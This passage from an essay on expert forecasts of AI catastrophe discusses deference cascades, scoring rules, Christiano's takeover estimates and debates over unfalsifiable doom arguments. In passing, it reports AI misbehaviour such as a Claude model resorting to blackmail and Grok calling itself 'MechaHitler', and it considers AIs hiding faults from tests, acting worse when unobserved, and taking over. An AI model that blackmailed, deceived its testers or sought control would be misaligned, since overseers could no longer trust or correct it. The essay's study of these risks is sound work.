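Deferring to others can also make a forecaster's published opinion less useful. Suppose Ruth publishes her 90% and four colleagues then publish estimates one at a time. Each colleague's own view is 10%, but each publishes the simple average of that and all the figures already published. The first averages 90% and 10% and publishes 50%. The second averages 90%, 50% and 10%, which also gives 50%, and the other two get the same result. The five published forecasts average 58%, although the five people's own views average only 26%.

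This is a deference cascade, in which people count the same opinion several times because it reaches them through others who have already deferred to it. None of the colleagues meant to give Ruth extra weight. If a thousand more people whose own view was 10% followed the same rule, they would all publish 50% too.

Lewis suggests reporting two numbers, your own view and your all-things-considered view. Other people should pool the first, and you should act on the second. Ruth's readers could then average the five people's own views and get 26%. Reporting both also lets people pursue unpopular ideas without believing that those ideas are probably right. The economist Scott Sumner says economists like him should look for the truth independently of the consensus, but should carry out the consensus policy if someone made them dictator. If everyone deferred in their research as well, nobody would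 find out when the experts were wrong. Larsen thinks people should generally say what they believe without deferring, even if this makes their statements less accurate on average, because others learn more from it.

Readers can easily mistake a forecaster's own view for a considered one that has been adjusted for other people's opinions. Ngo points out that people who state only their own views tend to look less well calibrated than people who have already adjusted theirs. Anyone who chooses experts by calibration alone may therefore end up deferring to people who are deferring to others. It helps when forecasters say which kind of number they are giving, but this can't fully separate the two. The forecaster who replied to Ord tries to publish something close to his own view to avoid cascades, but he formed that view by talking to many other people.

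### Expert opinions go out of date

A published estimate also needs a date, as Paul Christiano's case shows. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, he said in a 2023 podcast that there was "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover" that would leave many or most humans dead. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him opening a lecture in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

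These statements describe slightly different events. In 2026, Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and humans would be unable to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces a list of his 2023 estimates, which allow a better comparison. He gave a 22% chance of any kind of takeover, made up of 15% by AI systems that humans build and 7% by smarter systems that those might build later. He gave an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover.

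The 22% had no deadline, so in 2023 his figure for any three-year period was at most 22% and probably much lower. In 2026, he put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI develops as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but said the risk would be exceptionally high even then. He gave no overall figure. If he thinks full-speed development is as likely as not, that scenario alone contributes 25%, more than the 22% he once gave to all future years combined. So his estimate has almost certainly gone up, though it is hard to say by how much. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

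In the 2023 podcast, Christiano also spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. That figure assumed that human-level AI had already arrived, and he probably meant more by doom than a takeover, so its similarity to the coin flip of 2026 doesn't show that his view stayed the same. In the same year, he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future, in one way or another, within ten years of building powerful AI.

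If Tom arrived at his 10% in 2023 partly by deferring to Christiano, he is relying on an opinion that Christiano no longer holds, and Ruth should ask him when he last updated his estimate. But she can't use the coin-flip estimate to defend her 90%, because it is about takeover, and in 2023 Christiano thought only about half of takeovers would kill most people, let alone everyone.

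## When is it fair to criticise an expert for being uncertain?

Ruth doesn't have to defer to Tom. She might decide that he is being timid in saying 10%, and that anyone who faced the evidence would be closer to her 90%. People with moderate credences can reply that the more confident person has more to prove. One forecaster gives the example of two people who put the same claim at 0.3% and 30%. The first must be almost certain that 30% is too high, but the second can think it quite likely that 0.3% is about right.

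### Who has more to explain?

The argument treats your credence as an average. Let *B* be the best credence that anyone could form from the available information. You don't know what *B* is, but you would presumably adopt it if you found out, so your present credence should be the weighted average of its possible values. A rule called Markov's inequality then limits how likely you can think values far above your own are. If your credence is *p*, then for any higher figure *b*,

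P(*B* ≥ *b*) ≤ *p* / *b*

The person at 0.3% must be at least 99% sure that the best credence is below 30%. She can give at most a 1% chance (0.3/30) to its being 30% or more. If she gave that a 2% chance, it alone would bring her credence to at least 0.6%.

To see how much room the person at 30% has, apply the same rule to 1 − *B*, the best credence that the claim is false. For any lower figure *a*,

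P(*B* ≤ *a*) ≤ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *a*)

This comes to 0.7/0.997, so he can allow up to about a 70% chance that the best credence is 0.3% or lower. He reaches that limit only if he thinks the best credence is otherwise 100%. If he doesn't believe the evidence could justify more than 60%, his limit is about 50%, still far more than her 1%.

The same formulas apply to estimates of extinction from AI. In this table, 0.38% is the median superforecaster's estimate from the 2022 tournament and 99.99% is Roman Yampolskiy's:

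| Credences | Highest chance the lower person can give to the higher figure or above | Highest chance the higher person can give to the lower figure or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 10% | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10% and 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 10% and 90% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% and 99.99% | 10% | 0.01% |

The nearer someone's estimate is to 50%, the less they have to explain. Tom has less to explain than the superforecasters, and much less than Yampolskiy. But he and Ruth are equally far from 50%, so he can't use this argument against her criticism.

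Having more to explain doesn't make someone wrong. If you think your lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning and a friend gives it 30%, you must be nearly certain that your friend is mistaken, and you can say why. The bounds also show only how much doubt a person could have, and someone at 30% may have none. For example, someone who has counted 30 red balls in an urn of 100 knows that 0.3% is the wrong credence for drawing a red one. You can fairly ask a very confident person to explain how a well-informed opponent went so far wrong. Tom can ask this of a superforecaster at 0.38%, and of Yampolskiy.

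### The cost of too much doubt

Uncertain people can still be making a mistake, even if they have less to explain. LessWrong's *Underconfidence* defines this mistake as being "more uncertain than is justified" by your priors and the evidence you know about.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, being too unsure is as bad as being too sure by the same amount. If the evidence supports a credence *p* and you say *q*, your expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². When the evidence supports 0.9, saying 0.5 instead raises the expected score from 0.09 to 0.25. When the evidence supports 0.5, saying 0.9 instead raises it from 0.25 to 0.41. Both increases are 0.16.

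Some measures penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is −log₂ of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Saying 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.9 adds 0.53 to her expected penalty, while saying 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.5 adds 0.74. The penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. This is some reason to worry more about overconfidence, but underconfidence still worsens the score.

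In practice, whether too much doubt or too much confidence does more harm depends on the decision. Suppose a company can spend $60 million on a drug that will earn $100 million if it works. If the evidence supports a 0.9 probability that it works but the chief scientist says 0.5, the company turns down an expected profit of $30 million. If the evidence supports 0.5 and she says 0.9, the company goes ahead and should expect to lose $10 million. If the drug costs $80 million instead, the company turns down an expected $10 million in the first case and should expect to lose $30 million in the second.

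In *The Sin of Underconfidence* (2009), Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about a bias sometimes overcorrect for it. If you know people tend to be overconfident but not by how much, you may keep lowering your confidence without knowing when to stop. According to a summary of the essay, people who do this pass up opportunities and never test whether they are as incapable as they think. These harms come mostly from not trying, though, and you can try something without expecting it to work. A researcher who gives her idea a 10% chance should still pursue it if success would be worth fifty times the effort.

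You usually need many of an expert's forecasts to show that she is underconfident. If she gave 60% to each of 20 unrelated events and 18 of them happened, she was probably too cautious, because if 60% were the right probability, 18 or more would happen only about once in 280 tries. You can learn almost nothing about her confidence from a single event that she put at 60%. The record on AI gives little support to the general charge that experts are underconfident, since forecasters have tended to give ranges that were too narrow.

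### Can it be wrong to suspend judgement?

In *You Ought to Have Known*, Ichikawa (2022) distinguishes the mistake of believing things you shouldn't from the mistake of failing to believe things you should. Philosophers have paid much more attention to the first and still dispute whether suspending judgement can ever be a mistake.

Mona Simion thinks that suspending belief can be a mistake. Her example is Neda, who suspends belief whenever reliable experts say that vaccines are safe or that humans are changing the climate. Neda tells herself that scientists are sometimes wrong, so she will do her own research. *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe* argues that you have a duty to believe a claim if you have sufficient evidence for it and nothing defeats that evidence. Simion compares forming beliefs to breathing. Lungs malfunction if they take in the wrong gas, but also if they fail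 to take in plentiful oxygen.

On her account, a fact is evidence for you if you are in a position to know it and it makes the claim more probable given everything else you have to go on. This includes facts you have ignored, as long as they are easily available to you. You should read the newspaper on the table in front of you, but you have no duty to look for a letter under the doormat. An expert who hasn't heard about a competitor's unpublished experiment is therefore not resisting evidence. Experts also don't have to believe everything their evidence supports, because nobody can take in that much at once.

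An expert's reasonable doubt can become unreasonable when they ignore new evidence. In *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance* (2024), Simion adapts an example of Lackey's about a sexist scientist, Gabriel. One of his experiments strongly supports a hypothesis and another strongly supports its negation, so he suspends judgement. Then a colleague, Dana, tells him about a serious flaw in the second experiment. He ignores her because she is a woman, and stays undecided. His doubt was justified only until she told him about the flaw.

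Simion also explains why the simplest rule, that you should suspend judgement on whatever you don't know, doesn't work. Under that rule, someone who refuses to believe climate scientists is doing exactly what he should, because his refusal prevents him from knowing that their claims are true.

I think Simion is right about Neda and Gabriel, but her account is hard to use against Tom. She doesn't say how much evidence is enough. That hardly matters with vaccines, where there is so much evidence, but it is a large part of the dispute about extinction from AI. The duty she describes also concerns belief, in the sense of treating a question as settled, whereas Tom has given a credence. He could take in all the evidence and still end up at 10%. To accuse him of resisting evidence, Ruth would need to name something he has dismissed, as Gabriel dismissed Dana's warning.

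### Manufactured doubt

Ichikawa (2024), in *Epistemic Courage*, links a bias towards scepticism to a bias towards leaving things as they are. People who skip a vaccine because they aren't sure it is safe do as much harm to public health as people who skip it because they are sure it is dangerous. Yet the unsure group seems more reasonable, because we associate caution with good sense. A guest on an American news programme claimed in 2022 that scepticism "can never be wrong".

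Politicians can use professed uncertainty to deflect criticism. After the murder of the Saudi dissident Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had ordered it. President Trump wrote only that the prince might have known about it: "maybe he did and maybe he didn't!" He added that the full facts might never come out, and that the United States would remain a steadfast partner of Saudi Arabia. As Ichikawa points out, Trump could have answered any critic by saying that he was refusing to jump to conclusions.

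Companies have produced doubt on a larger scale. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry worked for decades to make the link between smoking and disease look unsettled, and how some of the scientists who helped it later cast doubt on global warming. The tobacco industry could keep selling cigarettes without proving they were safe, as long as the question seemed open.

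If someone would call the science unsettled whatever it showed, hearing him say so shouldn't change your confidence in either direction, because he would say it whether or not it was true. A scientist paid by a tobacco company may still find a real flaw in a study, and you can find out only by looking at the study.

Two experts can be equally unsure whether a new AI system is safe, yet one may want to delay its release and the other to go ahead. Doubt therefore doesn't always favour the status quo, and you can't tell who benefits from an expert's uncertainty until you know what she thinks follows from it.

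### The case for leaving doubters alone

Criticising doubt can do harm. If permissivists are right that the same evidence can justify different attitudes, a less certain expert may have made no mistake. But evidence that justifies any credence from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't justify 0.1, and Neda can't use permissivism to defend her doubts about vaccines.

Experts who expect criticism for sounding unsure may also claim more than they believe. Suppose three engineers put the chance that a dam will hold at 55%, 70% and 95%. If they say so, the people living below it will learn that the average is 73% and that one engineer is close to undecided. If a manager has made clear that he wants a firm answer, all three may say the dam will hold. The residents then hear a unanimous verdict and have no reason to ask the first engineer what is worrying her.

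Audiences already push experts to sound more certain, because people who can't check an adviser's accuracy tend to prefer a confident one. Nobody can check an expert's accuracy on extinction from AI, so demands for more confidence would probably make experts sound surer without their knowing any more. It is fair to criticise an expert for faults she can correct without pretending to be surer than she is.

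### Say what is wrong with the uncertainty

"You're too uncertain" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence:

| Complaint | What would support it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The number is wrong | A record of similar forecasts that missed in the same direction, or a conflict with the expert's other estimates | One surprising outcome |
| The reasoning is bad | A step that doesn't follow, or relevant evidence that the expert has ignored | A conclusion you dislike |
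| The doubt is one-sided | Two equally strong pieces of evidence that the expert treats differently | More doubt about one side than the other |
| The answer is too vague to score | The expert's own words, and a refusal to clarify them | A probability near 50% |
| The motive is bad | Signs that the expert would say the same whatever the evidence, such as private statements that contradict public ones | Something to gain from being believed |

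It usually makes sense to criticise vagueness first, because the expert can fix it in a sentence. "AI may pose an existential risk" is compatible with almost any future, but an expert could instead say "I give human extinction from AI a 50% chance by 2100". Nobody can score Timothy Gowers's "I don't know" either, but he wasn't asking anyone to adopt a forecast.

You can sometimes show that a probability estimate is wrong without waiting for the outcome. Suppose Tom says there is a 90% chance that someone builds an AI capable of causing extinction this century, and a 50% chance of extinction if they do. Those figures imply at least a 45% chance of extinction, so he can't consistently put it at 10%. But a critic should first find out whether an estimate reflects only the expert's own reading of the evidence or also takes account of other people's views. If Ruth complains that Geoffrey Hinton's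 10% to 20% misreads the evidence, he can answer that his own reading gives more than 50%. She would instead have to argue that he defers too much to people who are less worried.

An expert can arrive at a reasonable probability through bad reasoning. "The experts disagree, so it must be fifty-fifty" is a poor argument for 50%, even if 50% is correct. Ruth can criticise that argument without knowing the right figure herself.

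To show that Tom's doubt is one-sided, she needs a fair comparison. He might dismiss an experiment as artificial when an AI misbehaved in it, but be reassured by another in which the AI behaved well. She has a case if the second experiment was equally artificial, but not if it was larger and closer to real use.

An expert's motive is the weakest place to start a criticism. Proof that Tom says 10% to please his employer would give Ruth a reason to ignore his testimony, but it wouldn't help her work out the right figure.

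### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Confident people can also make claims that nobody can test. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will develop goals alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that if this theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an obvious interest in the theory being wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on it, but neither fact shows who is right.

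Barnett and colleagues want predictions about superintelligence to follow from a theory that has some evidence behind it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see an existing hostile superintelligence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, and that the two have since insisted their theory was compatible with whatever happened.

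Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence in their online appendix, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human, so these cases are evidence against AIs having alien goals. A commenter, S.K., replies that another model's obsession with spirals looks alien enough, and adds that human drives would be little comfort, since so many Germans came to support the Nazis. S.K.'s second point seems right to me, because an AI with the worst human motives and far more than human power would still be dangerous.

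The two sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its real goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that you could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since that person might conceivably be planning to poison everyone.

It can be reasonable to learn more from bad behaviour than from good. Suppose 95% of kind people are polite in job interviews, but so are 80% of unkind ones. If you think an applicant is as likely to be kind as not, politeness should raise your probability that she is kind only to 54%, while rudeness should lower it to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares can reason about chatbots in the same way. But they can't count every blackmail attempt in favour of their theory and give no weight to an AI that behaves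 well when it has a chance to misbehave. If seeing something would make you more confident, not seeing it must make you at least slightly less so.

Barnett and colleagues think the alarming theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and they wrote in November 2025 that this rarely if ever happened. S.K. replies that no known AI could take over or survive without humans, so none would gain anything by trying. If that is right, both sides expected the same thing, so the observation favours neither, and the two theories are equally hard to test against each other.

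That is a good reason to take doom seriously, but a poor reason to be nearly certain of it. If a theory has never predicted better than its rivals, the evidence so far hasn't favoured it over them, so any advantage it has must come from prior probabilities and arguments. Someone who is 99% confident of doom can allow only about a 1% chance that the best credence is 10% or lower. That is a lot of confidence to base on arguments that many well-informed people have read and rejected.

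Some defenders answer that arguments can be enough. In the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay, one points out that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so the lack of examples today doesn't refute an argument that they are coming. Others say that outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. For example, you can be sure that a top chess program will beat you without being able to guess its moves. Both points are correct, but we trust the chess prediction because such programs have beaten people in many games. Similarly, we can trust engineers' calculation that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried because their theory has worked for many other structures. Barnett and colleagues are asking for this kind of support.

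Barnett and colleagues also criticise the reasoning itself, which gives their opponents something definite to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans tastes that nobody could easily have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. One commenter objects that developers adjust those connections through a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, both of which DNA could easily encode. If so, developers have much less control than Barnett and colleagues' reply suggests.

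The other main dispute is whether humanity gets more than one try at making AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers have to succeed before AI is powerful enough to kill us, and that they would get no second chance. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs have the sort of power Microsoft has, which would make them hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. People would then have time to find faults and fix them. But an AI able to recognise tests might hide its faults until it was sure of winning.

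Here the two sides could each commit in advance to a prediction of how much worse AIs will behave when they believe nobody is testing them, and whether that gap will grow as AIs become more capable. A growing gap would support Yudkowsky and Soares, and a shrinking one would support Barnett and colleagues, though less strongly, because an AI that was good enough at deception would show no gap.

So the charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. It is a good reason to distrust near certainty about doom, but it doesn't show that doom is unlikely. A milder version of the charge applies to Ruth's 90%. Before she calls Tom timid, she should say what she expects to see in the next few years that he doesn't.

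### Very low and very unsure

Reassuring forecasts deserve the same scrutiny, even when the forecaster admits doubt. Another commenter on the essay gave a probability below 0.001% that within ten years a single AI would have more power than all humans and other AIs combined. When someone objected that this was wildly confident, he said that the figure was just a guess, but he endorsed it. He added that you can think an event very unlikely and still be extremely unsure of its probability, which might lie anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰.

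That is coherent, but all the uncertainty in his example is about how tiny the probability is. By Markov's inequality, someone whose credence is 0.001% can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the best credence is 1% or more. He must therefore be at least 99.9% sure that everyone whose credence is 1% or more is too worried, and he has to explain why even if he calls his figure a guess.

To his credit, he offered to bet up to $10,000, which is some evidence that he means what he says. He and another commenter discussed a deal in which he would pay $1,000 at once and receive $2,000, adjusted for stock market growth, at the end of 2034. He would have to pay first because money would be no use to the other person after a catastrophe. But he guessed that there was about a 25% chance that the other person would fail to repay him for ordinary reasons, and a much less than 1% chance of human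 extinction this century. The terms he would accept therefore depend far more on whether he trusts a stranger to repay him than on his estimate of the risk from AI.

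## Does uncertainty about AI catastrophe argue for calm or for caution?

Ruth and Tom could agree that nobody knows how AI will turn out and still draw opposite conclusions. Tom might say that the danger is too speculative to justify delaying a useful technology, while Ruth might object that nobody should build something so powerful without knowing what it will do.

### Does Cowen say that it will be fine?

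The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can predict AI's effects beyond the short term, but that "we should take the plunge" anyway. He points out that when printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would change. It helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He responds to high estimates of extinction risk with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely.

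Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander says that for years people had no idea when powerful AI would arrive and wrongly concluded that it wouldn't arrive soon.

Cowen expects great upheavals and a lot of harm from AI, though he thinks the good will considerably outweigh it. He supports and has funded research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and answers that nobody can stay on the ground. He argues that the long period of slow technological change is ending anyway, and that a country that holds back will face the upheaval without the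 benefits, perhaps with China in the lead. Someone who put the risk of extinction at several per cent could accept that argument. It is weaker as an argument against slowing down, since a passenger who has to fly can still wait for an inspection, but Cowen doubts that other countries would agree to wait.

Cowen comes closer to the fallacy when he discusses the size of the risk. He goes from saying that nobody can foresee such things to calling extinction a distant possibility that "simply should not impress you very much". But being unable to foresee the outcome doesn't make extinction unlikely. AI will either cause human extinction or not, so those two possibilities can't both be distant. Dividing survival into a thousand detailed futures can make each of them unlikely, but it doesn't change the chance of extinction. Alexander is therefore right about this step in Cowen's argument, but less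 fair to the argument as a whole, because Cowen also relies on what would happen if America held back.

Cowen argues more convincingly that people who talk about the future for long enough tend to become pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how a complicated society would carry on. If Ruth reached her 90% mainly by imagining disasters, this bias gives her some reason to lower it, but no way to know by how much.

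### What counts as a similar case?

Alexander looked for a sounder argument behind Cowen's conclusion and rejected three candidates. One is that you should treat a danger as impossible until someone proves it is real. Alexander says doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus outbreak, when they told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans even though nobody had yet studied the question.

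Another way to estimate the chance of extinction is to count the possible outcomes, but the answer then depends on how many outcomes one lists. If extinction is one of perhaps 100, its chance is about 1%. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy some uranium or kill us all. Listing 200 possibilities instead of 100 would halve the estimated chance that they kill us.

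The most serious argument for calm is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate of the risk close to that low base rate. Alexander replies that the rate depends on what you count. None of the perhaps hundred major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity. But by his count, more intelligent species have succeeded less intelligent ones about a dozen times among our ancestors, and wiped them out every time.

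A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much this choice matters. If something has happened *s* times in *n* tries, and you initially treated every possible frequency as equally likely, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no extinctions in 100 inventions, that is 1/102, or about 1%. With 12 extinctions in 12 successions, it is 13/14, or about 93%. Both counts are rough, because *Homo erectus*, unlike AI, wasn't designed, and if an invention had killed everyone, we wouldn't be here to count it. Even perfect counts wouldn't settle whether AI is more like an invention or a species.

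Alexander gives a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and he is right to press Cowen for a number too. "Distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, and a government might reasonably treat those very differently.

### When should doubt raise the estimate?

Critics often call figures like Ruth's overconfident and say she should lower hers because the future is hard to predict. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a post on LessWrong, replies that whether uncertainty justifies a lower figure depends on what happens by default.

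Flying is an example of default success. Decades of engineering have made it so safe that a crash usually takes several failures at once, such as bad weather, a communication fault and a pilot who skips the checklist. Writing an unfamiliar program is an example of default failure. The program usually crashes the first time, and after you fix one bug, another crashes it again. According to the post, failure is the default when people try something for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built, and both are true of building AI smarter than humans.

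Suppose you run a company's computer security and believe its system is almost certainly insecure. A colleague points out that you might be wrong because you don't completely understand the system. That shouldn't reassure anyone, because a system that confuses the people protecting it is unlikely to be safer than they think.

A pessimist's uncertainty can be a reason for alarm on one question and for hope on another. The post's author doesn't know how the first AI to surpass human scientists will behave, and finds this alarming because a safety plan that relies on particular assumptions about that AI will probably fail. But the author is also unsure whether governments will delay AI by more than ten years, and so is more hopeful than someone certain that governments would do nothing.

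The post describes how someone might reach 90%. Almost every detailed scenario they can imagine ends in extinction, so their model gives 99%. They are nearly certain that the model is wrong somewhere, but they expect most surprises to make things worse. A few would help, such as faster progress in understanding how AI systems work, or regulation that gave people another decade. Allowing for these lowers their estimate to 90%.

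A formula makes the disagreement clearer. If *w* is the chance that the model is wrong, and *r* is the risk if it is, then

P(doom) = (1 − *w*) × 99% + *w* × *r*

| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong: 1% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 11% | 55% | 91% |

Two people who are both 90% sure that the model is wrong can still put the risk of catastrophe at 11% and 91%, because they disagree about how dangerous AI would be if it is wrong. The same formula works for models that predict a low risk. If Tom has reasons to put the risk at 10%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that those reasons are mistaken and that the risk would then be 50%, his overall estimate should be 18%.

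Several commenters objected that the default is what's in dispute. One couldn't see how failure would be the default without assuming the model that sceptics reject, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal. Another compared AI to an enormous bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. Sceptics doubt that anyone can make the chemical or that it would explode, not that the bomb would be hard to defuse. The post's author agreed that the post shouldn't, on its own, convince a sceptic that P(doom) is high.

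This objection also weakens the security example. Insecure systems get broken into because criminals are already trying, whereas nobody has settled whether powerful AIs would try to escape human control. The post does refute the argument that the future's unpredictability is enough to justify a low figure. It recommends giving specific reasons for optimism instead, and Ruth should give Tom equally specific reasons for thinking failure is the default.

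### Averaging over models

You don't have to choose one model. Suppose you give 90% weight to a model in which AI is an ordinary technology with a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and 10% to a model in which AI is more like a rival species and the chance is 20%. If one of them must be right, your overall probability is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.009%

Nearly all of this comes from the model that you think is probably wrong. You could cut the 0.01% to zero and still be at 2%. To get down to 0.1% overall, you would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the rival-species model is wrong, which is why people with very low estimates have so much to explain. (A geometric average of the odds would give only about 0.02%, but it is the wrong rule for models that can't both be true.)

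Anybody could raise your estimate by inventing a frightening model, so the 10% weight needs support, perhaps from the model's past predictions or from well-informed people who accept it. If the rival-species model deserved a weight of only one in 1,000, your total would be about 0.03%.

### Chappell's case for caution

The philosopher Richard Chappell relies on this kind of averaging in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He describes himself as agnostic about existential risk. He doesn't know whether to trust humanity's long record of survival, the fate of earlier hominids, the experts or his own reading of the arguments, so he gives some weight to each. He considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% a reasonable estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century, and leans towards 1%. He can imagine an argument that would lower his estimate to 0.1%, but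 not one that would refute every pessimistic approach at once. He compares this to living near a nuclear power plant, which you would want to have safety engineers even if the chance of a catastrophic failure in your lifetime were below 1 in 1,000.

In January 2026, Chappell applied this reasoning to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thinks someone will eventually build it, and that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of this within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards, and even if AI improved slowly, people might gradually lose control of their future. He holds that a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to call for urgent research and precautions. He leaves open what the precautions should be, because he is arguing against people who don't think AI safety is worth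 discussing.

One commenter replied that without evidence, the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, and that today's language models provide no such evidence because, for example, they can't work out which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. The commenter added that people have been too excited about computers before. In 1843, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do, and the first general-purpose digital computer came a century later.

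Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely than usual in a decade when AI has made extraordinary progress and some experts think it may be close. Lovelace could have thought her own time more promising than most and still been 99% sure that progress would soon stall. Chappell's answer is good because the argument needs only the remaining 1% chance that progress continues. Events have also strengthened it. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that AI progress, already very fast, appeared to be accelerating.

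The same commenter also argued that extra work on AI safety would be a poor use of money, even if the 1% figure were right, because companies, universities and some governments already take the danger seriously and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. These objections challenge what Chappell infers from his agnosticism, not the agnosticism itself. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. The total risk is then 0.1%, or about 8 million expected deaths. A research programme that cut that risk by a hundredth would save 80,000 lives on average, but a programme might also make no difference, and Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to judge. He has shown that the danger deserves investigation, but not that any particular project deserves funding.

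Researchers now have something to study, though. Cotra reports that after a wave of incidents involving misaligned AI systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety.

Another commenter complained that nobody can test a claim such as "there is a 2% chance of superintelligence within ten years". If the decade passes without it, people who said 0.002%, 2%, 20% and 60% can all insist that they were right. Such a decade would still favour the 0.002% forecast over the 60% one by 2.5 to 1, but over the 2% one by only about 1.02 to 1. So the complaint is fair for small probabilities, which are the ones Chappell relies on.

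Cowen sounds calm and Chappell sounds cautious, but both support research on AI safety. Slowing AI down is harder to justify by agnosticism alone, because an agnostic should also give some weight to models in which delay is dangerous. Cowen, for example, thinks AI could help with other existential risks. Suppose a delay would cut the risk that AI causes extinction from 2% to 1.5%, but add a 0.3% risk of extinction from a war or pandemic that AI would have prevented. The delay would be worthwhile, but if it added 0.6% instead, it would do more harm than good.

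### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers use physics to estimate the risk from an asteroid. People forecasting extinction from AI have neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as guesses that look more rigorous than they are. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether the forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which a guess doesn't provide.

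In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. In his terms, roulette is a risk and extinction from AI is an uncertainty. Some decision rules don't use probabilities. One of them, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It seems to favour caution, since few outcomes are worse than extinction. But if holding AI back could also end in extinction, because of a pandemic that AI would have stopped, the two options have the same worst outcome and maximin doesn't favour either.

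Unreliable estimates also undercut confidence in doing nothing, because nobody can say that a risk is safe to ignore without knowing whether it is closer to 0.01% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments hear about many speculative dangers and can't restrict everything that might cause one. That reply is strong against burdensome policies but much weaker against those that impose little burden. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

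How reliable a risk estimate needs to be depends on the policy. Suppose safety tests for new AI systems are justified if the risk of extinction is above 0.1%, while a ten-year halt is justified only above 20%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38%), Tom (10%) and Ruth (90%) should all support the tests, so a government doesn't need to know which of them is right. Only Ruth should support the halt. Her case for it depends entirely on her estimate being much better than theirs, and nobody has a track record that could show this.

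### Low risk, weak evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how an assessor can accept a reassuring conclusion without agreeing that it deserves so much confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examined whether the company's AI models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February.

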